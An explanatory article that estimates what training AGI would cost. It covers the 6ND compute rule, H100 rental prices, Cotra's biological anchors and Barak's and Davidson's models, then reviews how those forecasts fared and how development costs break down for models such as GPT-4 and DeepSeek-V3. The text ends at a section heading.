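# Training compute as the main cost of building AGI, and what a more efficient language model saves

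## What a training run is and how its cost is calculated

Training compute is all the arithmetic that computers carry out to produce an AI model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this arithmetic on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks or months, and they pay for it by renting the chips or by buying them. People who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the intellectual work people do, often reason from the size of that bill to the value of small technical improvements. Their argument has three steps:

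1. Training the first AGI will cost X dollars, where X is very large.
2. X is most of what the developer will spend on building it.
3. A method that reaches the same result with 1% less compute therefore saves about 1% of X.

If X were $10 billion, the saving would be $100 million, enough to pay a good many researchers.

Nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, so the estimated training cost X may be wrong by orders of magnitude. Experiments and salaries may cost more than training, in which case 1% of X is a small part of the budget. An efficiency gain that researchers measure on a small model may disappear on a large one, or cost more to find than it saves.

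### What the developer pays for

A language model is a very long calculation that contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Text enters the calculation as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

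In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing software, a checker scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the kind of output that scored well more likely. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, although more compute in the initial training still helps. An estimate that counts only pretraining therefore misses a growing part of the work.

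Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Accountants can list it separately from training, but the two overlap technically because RL includes a great deal of inference. The model has to write out its attempts before they can be scored.

Developers track progress in pretraining by the loss, the average error of the model's predictions. Suppose the text is "she poured the milk into her tea", and the model, given everything up to "her", assigns "tea" a probability of 25%. Its loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, or about 1.39. A higher probability for "tea" would give a lower loss. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, and the loss is its natural logarithm. Here the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely words.

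Losses per token are hard to compare between models because developers cut text into tokens in different ways. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions per page, but each is harder. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, noted that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and how text is cut into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the total loss in bits by the number of bytes in the original text, which is the same for every model. Their dataset held 96 gigabytes of text, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 4.2 bytes per token. On such text, a loss of 2.9 per token, divided by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) to convert it to bits, is about 4.2 bits per token, or almost exactly 1 bit per byte.

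Converting a reduction in loss into a reduction in compute cost requires a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. A 1% lower loss does not necessarily mean a 1% lower compute cost.

Two estimates of what AGI will cost may differ a hundredfold simply because they define AGI differently. Most authors take AGI to mean a system that can do nearly every intellectual task a capable person can do. Some add that it must do so more cheaply than the person, and some include physical work. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, uses the term "transformative AI", which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The study forecasts when a single training run will cost $233 billion, about 1% of American GDP in 2021. Epoch AI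 took this spending threshold from a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and it is not an estimate of the AI's price. Bengio and colleagues write of "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and today's models already meet that description.

### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication or an addition. For a language model the total comes to about six of them per parameter per token:

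C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or 10^26 FLOP.

In a university lecture on training large models, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) derive the 6 by following a single parameter as the model trains on one token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction. The chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes 2 operations. In the backward pass, the chip works out how to reduce the error. It calculates how the loss would change if the parameter changed, which is used to adjust the parameter. It also calculates how the loss would change if the incoming number changed, which is used to adjust the previous layer, where that number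 was produced. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes 4 operations and the whole cycle takes 6.

The online guide *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* contains the same derivation for whole matrices of parameters, and EleutherAI's *transformer math* has the same split into 2 operations per parameter for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. Inference needs only the forward pass, so running a model on a token takes about a third of the arithmetic of training it on that token.

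The rule is an approximation, and it is less accurate for some current models. Kaplan and colleagues left out the arithmetic that grows with the context length, which is the amount of text the model takes into account at once. The omitted arithmetic, as a fraction of the arithmetic they counted, equals the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values it carries for each token). Their own runs mostly used contexts of 1,024 tokens, and for a model 12,288 wide the omission would then be 0.7%. With a context of 128,000 tokens, it would be 87% for the same model, and the rule would miss nearly half of the real total. Developers usually do most of pretraining on shorter contexts, which limits the error.

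Many recent models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. For these models, N must be the number of parameters active on each token. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion per token, putting the full trillion into the formula makes the answer twenty times too high.

Compute for reinforcement learning is counted separately because the model generates tokens as well as training on them. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes another 6. A developer who generates four tokens for each one used in an update therefore uses 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per parameter for each training token, more than twice the 6 that the rule gives.

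### From arithmetic to dollars

A chip has a peak speed, the number of operations per second that it could do if it never had to wait. In practice it waits for data from memory and for results from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run really achieves. To get from FLOP to dollars, one divides the compute by the speed the chips really reach, which gives chip-seconds, then turns these into chip-hours and multiplies by the price of a chip for an hour:

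chip-hours = C ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour:

- Each chip does 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.
- The run takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
- Dividing by 3,600 gives about 69.4 million chip-hours.
- At $2 each, these cost about $139 million, or $140 million in round numbers.

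A cluster of 30,000 such chips would finish in a little over three months. Put another way, each dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP.

The example uses the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022 and that developers still rent in large numbers. Its peak for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic is about 989 trillion operations per second, within about 1% of 10^15. Nvidia also advertises a peak twice as high, but it requires half of the parameters to be zero in a fixed pattern, and normal training cannot use it. Calculating with that higher figure would give half the correct cost. Training in 8-bit arithmetic does double the peak, and some developers now do much of their training that way.

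Epoch AI assumed 35% utilisation for every system in its 2023 dataset and warned that published utilisation figures are often unreliable. At 35%, the example run would cost $159 million. Halving utilisation from 40% to 20% would double the run's chip-hours and cost, while halving the price per chip-hour would halve the cost. Raising utilisation therefore saves money, just as a method that needs less arithmetic does, but leaves the FLOP count unchanged.

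The hourly price of a GPU is the least stable of the inputs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. A Korean news report, 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), cites the trading platform Ornn's price of $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, up from $2.69 a month earlier. By mid-October the price had dropped back. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals from specialist cloud companies and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates at 34 providers. The two series cover different data and dates, but completed rentals can be expected to fall below advertised rates because large customers seldom pay the list price.

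The trend since then is less clear. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported on 30 November that rental prices had risen over the year while the prices AI companies charge their users fell. However, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. Two dollars is a round number within the range of the past fourteen months, though on the low side for late 2026. The table shows how each change affects the example run.

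| Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $2.00 | 69 million | $139 million |
| 20% | $2.00 | 139 million | $278 million |
| 40% | $1.00 | 69 million | $69 million |
| 40% | $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | 69 million | $163 million |
| 40% | $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | 69 million | $190 million |
| 40% | $3.53 (advertised median, October 2026) | 69 million | $245 million |

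Newer chips change the calculated cost less than their speed suggests, because they also rent for more. The Korean report lists Nvidia's B200 at $6.75 an hour, about twice the H100's price on the same day. The B200 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic, so a FLOP on it was only about 10% cheaper. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but rented for 39% more, because customers were paying for its larger and faster memory. The calculation above accounts for memory only through utilisation.

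Large developers often own their chips or have private contracts, so Epoch AI treats cloud prices, which include the cloud company's profit, as an upper bound. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) priced several dozen models both at rental rates and as if the developer owned the chips, and found that rental rates gave figures about twice as high on average. For owned chips, it counted the value they lost during the run. It assumed that hardware loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves 72% after one year. A chip that costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, would then lose about $1.47 of value in each hour of its first use. Epoch AI's 2023 study assumed more simply that developers replace hardware after two years, which puts the same chip at $2.28 an hour. Electricity is extra in both cases. The example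 run costs $102 million on the first assumption and $159 million on the second.

Neither figure is the amount a developer must raise before starting. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $800 million to buy. They estimated that the training run cost $40 million, which covers electricity and the part of the hardware's value that the run used up.

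The $140 million covers only the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Cottier and colleagues estimated that experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments bring the total to between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, and staff pay is an additional cost. Epoch AI warned that even for the final run its estimates could be several times too high or too low. An error of that size hardly affects whether AGI will cost millions or trillions, but it matters a good deal in judging whether a 1% saving will pay for the team that found it.

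### What a better method changes

Researchers describe the gain from a better method by its compute multiplier, m, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method takes 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one takes half of that, m is 2. The new method saves a fraction 1 − 1/m of the compute, so a multiplier of 2 saves 50% and a multiplier of 10 saves 90%. A method that needs 1% less compute has a multiplier of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. On the example run, it saves about 694,000 of the 69.4 million chip-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour.

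A reduction in FLOP lowers the dollar cost by the same proportion only if a chip-hour costs the same and performs the same number of operations under both methods. A new method may need 1% fewer operations but leave the chips idle more often. If utilisation falls from 40% to 39%, the run needs about 2.6% more chip-hours per operation, and the developer pays more than before.

Effective compute is the actual compute of a training run multiplied by the efficiency gains from better methods since some reference date. If methods have become five times as efficient since the start of 2024, a run of 10^26 FLOP today has an effective compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024 terms, because a developer using the methods of early 2024 would have needed that much to train an equally good model. Forecasters like the measure because it puts bigger clusters and better algorithms on one scale. But multiplying the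 gains from different methods together is safe only if they are independent. Two methods that each save 1% of compute save about 2% together if they remove different kinds of waste, and perhaps no more than 1% if they remove the same kind.

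## Estimating what it would cost to train AGI

The example run above starts from a known number of FLOP. Nobody knows that number for AGI, so forecasters guess it and work forward from the guess. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Guess R, the compute that AGI would need with the methods of some base year.
2. Divide R by A, the factor by which methods have improved since that year.
3. Divide again by P, the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. The result is the cost of the training run.
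4. Compare this cost with W, the most that anyone would pay for a single run.

cost = R ÷ (A × P)

Better methods and cheaper chips raise A and P over time, so the cost falls, while W tends to rise as the industry grows. The forecast date is the first year the cost is below W. Forecasters have mostly wanted this date, but the procedure also yields a dollar figure, the X in the argument about 1% savings.

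### The biological anchors report

The fullest estimate is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft of more than 200 pages by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning a single model whose copies would together count as transformative AI (TAI). She associated TAI with world economic growth rising from about 3% to about 30% a year.

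Her starting point was the human brain, the one system known to have general intelligence. She put the brain at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second and guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as many. To get from the cost of running such a model to the cost of training it, she used this formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

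A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that much data is three or four words. The horizon length is how long the model must run before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It is about a second for next-word prediction, but could be months for running a research project.

The number of data points depends on the number of parameters. Typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, and Cotra thought 0.1 to 10 passes per second would match human speed. A model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would then have 10^13 to 10^17 parameters, and she centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. The scaling laws of 2020 implied roughly 10^13 data points for a model of that size.

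The formula gives 10^16 × 30 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^30 FLOP, for a horizon of 30 seconds, and 3 × 10^36 FLOP for a horizon of one year, which is about 3 × 10^7 seconds. Cotra's own medians, which she got by multiplying probability distributions instead of single numbers, are somewhat higher, but the horizon has the same effect on them. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

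She argued that a short horizon could be enough for much useful work, such as answering customer calls or suggesting the next line of code. This work gives feedback within seconds or minutes, so a developer could train a model for it on short examples. But a transformative model might need an ability like learning a new skill from very little experience. Natural selection produced that ability in people over many generations, and each test of it took years. A developer who had to search for it in a similar way would need a very long horizon.

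Cotra therefore split the estimate into short, medium and long horizons and added three anchors based on other biological quantities. The table lists the medians from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 summary of the report.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10^32 |
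| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10^37 |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because machines learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on roughly a hundred human lifetimes of reading. She still gave this anchor little weight because it implied that a company could quite possibly have trained a transformative model already, or could do so for $30 million to $1 billion. Several companies had that much money and had not done it.

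For the evolution anchor, she multiplied about 10^16 seconds of evolution by 10^21 animals alive at a time, treating each as having the brain of a nematode worm. If each brain does about 10^4 FLOP per second, the total is 10^41 FLOP.

The genome anchor cuts the model to 750 million parameters, on the reasoning that evolution searched over compact genomes, not whole brains. Cotra tested it with the mouse, whose genome is about as long as ours. She supposed that a model would need to be at least a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to learn new video games as well as a person does. Training an ordinary network of that size to do this would have cost about $200 million in 2020, but the genome anchor implies a cost of only about $2.25 million. Nobody had managed to build such a model, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor.

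She put 65% of her probability on the three neural-network anchors, 10% each on the genome and evolution anchors, and 5% on the lifetime anchor. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six were too low.

### From compute to a date

For the other inputs, Cotra mostly extended trends. She assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) explains Cotra's reasoning on spending. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. By 2040, a company might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a whole project. Since a project costs two to ten times as much as its final training run, that run might cost $100 billion. A hundredfold increase in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years, which she rounded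 to two. She capped long-run spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, with the Manhattan and Apollo projects as precedents.

The next table shows the calculation for the medium-horizon anchor alone, with a single value for each input. It assumes that compute needs and compute prices both halve every two and a half years, and that a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, about what Cotra expected in 2020.

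| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the run | Most anyone would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.5 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^17 | $19 quadrillion | $1 billion |
| 2035 | 4.7 × 10^32 | 6.4 × 10^18 | $73 trillion | $32 billion |
| 2040 | 1.2 × 10^32 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $4.6 trillion | $180 billion |
| 2045 | 2.9 × 10^31 | 1.0 × 10^20 | $290 billion | $470 billion |

The cost falls sixteenfold every five years, and the two right-hand columns cross in about 2044. Using all six anchors and full probability distributions, Cotra estimated a chance of about 8% that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Other inputs she found defensible gave quite different answers. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probabilities for 2036 as 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 45% on aggressive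 ones. When she posted the report for comment, as *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

### Why only training compute sets the date

In this procedure, AGI becomes possible once someone can pay for the final training run. Epoch AI gives several reasons for this focus on compute. Many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and worked well only once researchers had enough compute to run them. By the summary's figures, training compute had grown about 10-billion-fold since 2010, while efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. Scaling laws suggested that more compute would keep producing better models. Compute is also easier to measure than ideas or data quality, which have no good unit.

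Cotra accounts for staff and experiments only by assuming that a project costs two to ten times as much as its final training run. On those numbers, the final run is 10% to 50% of the project's budget, so a method that makes the run 1% cheaper saves 0.1% to 0.5% of the total, unless it also makes the experiments cheaper.

She left out the cost of collecting data because she expected it to be small beside the cost of compute. In a review under *Draft report on AI timelines*, a reader argued that people who disagree can still use the framework by raising the requirement and replacing the trend in algorithms with their own trend in data collection. That is true, but the answer then depends on a trend that is much harder to measure. The calculation stops once the model is trained, so it also excludes the cost of deployment.

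### Barak's estimate from model size

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, did a much shorter calculation in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) that makes no assumptions about evolution. He defined AGI as a system that can do the work of an above-average employee in many remote jobs. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that larger versions of existing language models would reach AGI, and asked how much larger they would have to be.

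He estimated 10 to 100 trillion parameters, compared with about half a trillion in the largest models he discussed. This was partly because AGI would need to be more reliable. A model that is right 95% of the time looks excellent on single questions, but it completes 20 dependent steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. Removing the last few errors tends to take disproportionately more scale. A useful employee also remembers last week and last year, while GPT-3 could take in about three pages of text.

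Training cost rises with the square of model size. A model with twice the parameters needs twice the arithmetic for each token, and it should also train on twice as many tokens, so the bill is four times as high. Barak took $5 million as the cost of GPT-3, which he treated as a model of about 100 billion parameters. A model with X trillion parameters is 10X times as large and costs 100X² times as much:

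cost = $5 million × 100 × X²

This gives $50 billion for a model with 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for one with 100 trillion. Training these models would take about 1.2 × 10^28 and 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP under the 6ND rule, assuming a common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Both are below Cotra's short-horizon median, mainly because Barak did not multiply by a horizon. Training them would cost $17 billion and $1.7 trillion at the example run's 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

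Barak and Cotra also disagreed about how much anyone would pay. Barak thought that a system costing more than $100 billion to train might never get built, noting that the Large Hadron Collider had cost less than $5 billion. Cotra's spending path reaches $100 billion for a training run around 2040.

Barak also worried about the cost of inference. A person speaks about 200 tokens a minute, or roughly 10,000 an hour, and he estimated that a dollar would buy 10,000/X tokens from a model with X trillion parameters. Matching human speech would therefore cost about $X an hour. But a worker also thinks before speaking, and a reliable system may have to make many attempts and choose the best, so he allowed for 10 to 100 times as many tokens. This raises the cost to between $10X and $100X an hour. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, that is $100 to $1,000 an hour, the upper end of which is more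 than most employers would pay.

Barak's inference estimate depends heavily on one adjustment. The arithmetic alone gives about a million divided by X tokens per dollar, but he assumed a hundredth of that because real systems at the time fell far short of it. If engineers made those systems ten times more efficient, his hourly prices would fall by a factor of ten. Mixture-of-experts designs would lower them further. His general point still holds. AGI could be affordable to train but too expensive to use, and then training it, or finding a cheaper way to train it, would be worth much less.

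### Adding research effort

In Cotra's calculation, methods improve at a rate she set in advance. In a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, the rate depends on how much research people and machines do. More capable AI takes over some of the work of improving algorithms and chips, which makes the next generation cheaper to train, and that generation takes over more of the work. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

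The feedback also makes the cost of AGI harder to define. If earlier models did some of the research that made the final run cheap, the cost of AGI includes the money spent on training and running those models. A forecaster who counts only the final run would then underestimate X and miss many of the places where a more efficient method saves money.

Other estimates keep the structure of the calculation but replace the comparison with the brain. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* lets users adjust investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, much as Cotra's spreadsheet does, and uses scaling laws to set a bound on the required compute. This avoids having to estimate how many FLOP it takes to match a synapse, but assumes that a model with a low enough loss on human text will have the abilities that matter.

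### How the inputs have fared

Alexander's retrospective uses John Crox's 2025 comparison of these forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The forecasts of spending and of FLOP per dollar were fairly close. The forecast of algorithmic progress was the furthest off. According to Alexander, Cotra assumed that methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about 200% more efficient, which means that efficiency tripled each year instead of growing 1.3 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, collects three other recent estimates, which range from about three to four times a year.

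Because the error compounds, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 150 by 2026. Over six years, a gain of 1.3 times a year comes to about 5 times, while 3 times a year comes to 729 times.

Total effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while forecasters had expected 3.6-fold. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 in that threefold difference. Physical compute accounts for the other 1.3, partly because developers started training for longer, which the forecasters had ignored. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI in these models as about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering it would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year, reaching AGI in 2042, or just under 12 years at 10.7-fold, reaching it in 2032. Crox's rerun of Davidson's full model with the newer data gave 2030.

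Cotra took her figure from a single study, and wrote that she spent less time on this input than on any other major one. In it, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained six image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012, halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers would improve faster on one narrow, well-defined test than on something as vague as transformative AI. Later research found instead that progress is slow on easy tasks, where the simple improvements are already in use, and faster on hard ones. Even the unadjusted 68% would have been far too low.

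Her price forecast is harder to judge. In 2022 she raised her forecast for 2025 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, about nine times the original, because newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid two to three times less than she had assumed, and utilisation had risen from a third to a half. At $2 an hour, an H100 delivers 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which is much closer to her original forecast. Large developers that own their chips pay less than $2 an hour, but it is hard to see how their costs could be five times lower.

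A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much these inputs can matter even when the required compute stays the same. Hadshar put the median forecasts of about 30 superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, into Cotra's model, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters had expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and spending to double only every 8.4 years. The spending forecast was already wrong by 2023. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with compute needs halving every 1.6 years, but their question covered only image recognition.

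Recent progress also gives some evidence about the anchors themselves. With methods improving threefold a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP today is worth about 7 × 10^28 in 2020 terms, which is past the lifetime anchor's median. Developers have trained models on that scale, but the world economy is not growing by 30% a year. Alexander also argues that the shortest horizons are ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and, as he wrote in February, were close to managing tasks that take a day. It is not clear that this follows, because Cotra's horizon is the time needed to judge a change during training, while Alexander's figures measure how long a task takes a person. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token can now do hours of work, which looks more like evidence that training on short horizons can teach models to do much longer tasks.

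### Starting from the budget

Another approach is to start with a budget and estimate how much compute it would buy. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* (2025) uses the US government's peak spending on NASA during the Apollo programme, which was 0.8% of GDP, equivalent to about $244 billion a year today. Three years of spending at that level would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, several thousand times the size of GPT-4's. Peak spending on the Manhattan Project was 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year.

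This estimate does not depend on a guess about how much compute AGI needs, so it cannot show whether the money would be enough. It also uses a higher price per FLOP than the example run. Spending $732 billion on 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP buys 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, less than a quarter of the rental figure, because the project buys its chips outright and the calculation counts only 100 days of their work. Renting the same amount of compute at $2 an hour would cost $167 billion, if that many chips were available to rent. The $167 billion figure is the better guide to what a 1% efficiency gain would save, because a project that bought its chips and finished its run a day early could use them for something else but would not get 1% of the purchase price back.

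### How far the cost depends on required compute

If AGI needs 10^28 FLOP with the methods in use when the training run begins, the run costs $13.9 billion at 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and a 1% saving is worth $139 million. If AGI needs 10^31 FLOP and the price is the same, the run costs $13.9 trillion and a 1% saving is worth $139 billion. These estimates differ only in the amount of compute AGI is assumed to need, which nobody can measure. Both assumed amounts are lower than most of the medians in Cotra's table, although hers are for 2020 methods and would be about 700 times smaller with today's.

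The uncertainty in the other inputs is mostly small by comparison:

| Input | Low and high values | Effect on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 40% and 20% | 2 times |
| Price of an H100 for an hour | $1.70 and $3.53 | 2 times |
| Algorithmic progress, 2020 to 2026 | 3 times and 1.3 times a year | 150 times |
| Required compute, short and long horizons | 10^32 and 10^37 FLOP | 100,000 times |
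| Required compute, all six anchors | 10^28 and 10^41 FLOP | 10 trillion times |

Algorithmic progress is the only other input whose error comes close to the largest source of error in the estimate, and only because its error compounds over the years. Negotiating a lower chip price or measuring utilisation more carefully barely affects the estimate.

The estimated date of AGI is much less sensitive to the compute requirement than the estimated training cost is, because the cost rises in direct proportion to the requirement. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a requirement a thousand times larger delays AGI by about three years. At the 3.6-fold growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, the delay is a little over five years. Alexander could conclude that the choice among the horizon anchors hardly mattered because he was judging a forecast of when AGI would arrive. The choice matters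 much more for estimating what 1% of the training bill is worth.

However, nobody would pay $13.9 trillion, more than half of what the United States produced in 2021, so developers would have to wait for the cost to fall. If methods improve threefold a year and the price of compute halves every two and a half years, the cost of achieving the same result falls about fourfold a year, and the run would cost $139 billion in a little over three years. If developers train AGI as soon as they can afford to, they will pay roughly the largest budget available at the time, however much compute AGI requires. On Cotra's spending path, that budget grows from $1 billion in 2025 to about $470 billion in 2045. This range is wide, but far narrower than the range for required compute, and forecasters can check it against what companies spend. This budget-based estimate is too high if a new method suddenly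 makes AGI cheap, since the developer who found it would not need the whole budget. It also can't provide a figure if AGI requires so much compute that costs stop falling before anyone can afford it.

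## Checking whether training is the largest cost

The estimates so far are of X, the cost of the final training run. The next step of the argument assumes that X is most of what a developer will spend on building AGI. People who defend it often cite evidence for something weaker, such as the fact that AI companies spend more on chips than on salaries. Four claims are easy to run together:

1. Compute is an AI developer's largest cost.
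2. Compute for research and training is its largest cost, even without the compute that serves customers.
3. The final training run is its largest cost.
4. The final training run will be the largest cost of building AGI.

The argument depends on the last of these, which nobody can check yet. Company accounts show what a developer spends on compute, and sometimes how much of that goes to research. They rarely list the cost of final training runs, so outsiders have to estimate it from chip counts, model sizes and prices.

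The answer also depends on which costs count as building. A company that sells access to its models pays for inference and sales staff, but it could create a model without either. Leaving these costs out makes training's share larger. The shares in this section are of three different totals: the cost of developing one model, a company's compute for research and development (R&D), and everything the company spends.

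### The cost of developing one model

Cottier and colleagues made the first detailed breakdown of development costs. Two of their three costing methods, one for owned chips and one for rented chips, cover only the final training run. The third covers a model's whole development, from the first experiments to publication, and includes researchers' and engineers' pay. This method takes much more work, so they applied it to only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3.

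| Part of the development cost | Counting staff's company shares as pay | Not counting them |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research staff | 29–49% | about 20–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Each range runs from the lowest value among the four models to the highest. Hardware was the largest cost, or tied for the largest, for all four.

The staff figures are less certain. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors listed on each model's paper, guessed how much of their time they had spent on it, and multiplied by typical pay. For most models, they assumed that a contributor spent between 5% and 80% of their time on the model, with a median of 20%, and they put median pay at $330,000 a year. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, at 49%, partly because its paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. They thought such a high share was probably unusual,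 since Google also makes its own chips, which cost it less than Nvidia's would. The staff share hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost rose from $4 million to $90 million.

The $90 million covers the hardware for all of GPT-4's development, while the final run cost $40 million. If hardware was 47% to 64% of the total, development cost between $141 million and $191 million. So even in this early data, the final run was about a quarter of the cost of development (21% to 28%).

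But nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute the experiments had used. Cottier and colleagues based their factor of 1.2 to 4 on what was known about GPT-3, OPT-175B, the open model BLOOM, and Meta's computing infrastructure. Multiplying $40 million by about 2.2, the middle of that range, gives roughly $90 million. If the true factor for GPT-4 was 4, the final run used a quarter of the compute and accounted for a still smaller part of the total cost. They also left out the cost of data and counted only the servers and network in the cost of the data centre. All four models date from 2020 to 2023, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

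### What DeepSeek's figure covers

DeepSeek-V3 probably has the best-known training cost of any model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, put it at $5.576 million in the technical report it released with the model in December 2024. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same arithmetic speed for this purpose but slower connections between chips.

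The number is believable for what it covers, because it implies that the chips ran at a plausible share of their peak speed. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, so each chip did about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is 35% of the chip's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic and about 17% of its peak for 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of the work.

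DeepSeek also stated that the $5.6 million figure excludes its earlier research and its experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure excludes salaries and the purchase price of the chips too. Comparing it with the billions that an American developer spends in a year means comparing one final run with a whole company's budget.

### Final runs in research budgets

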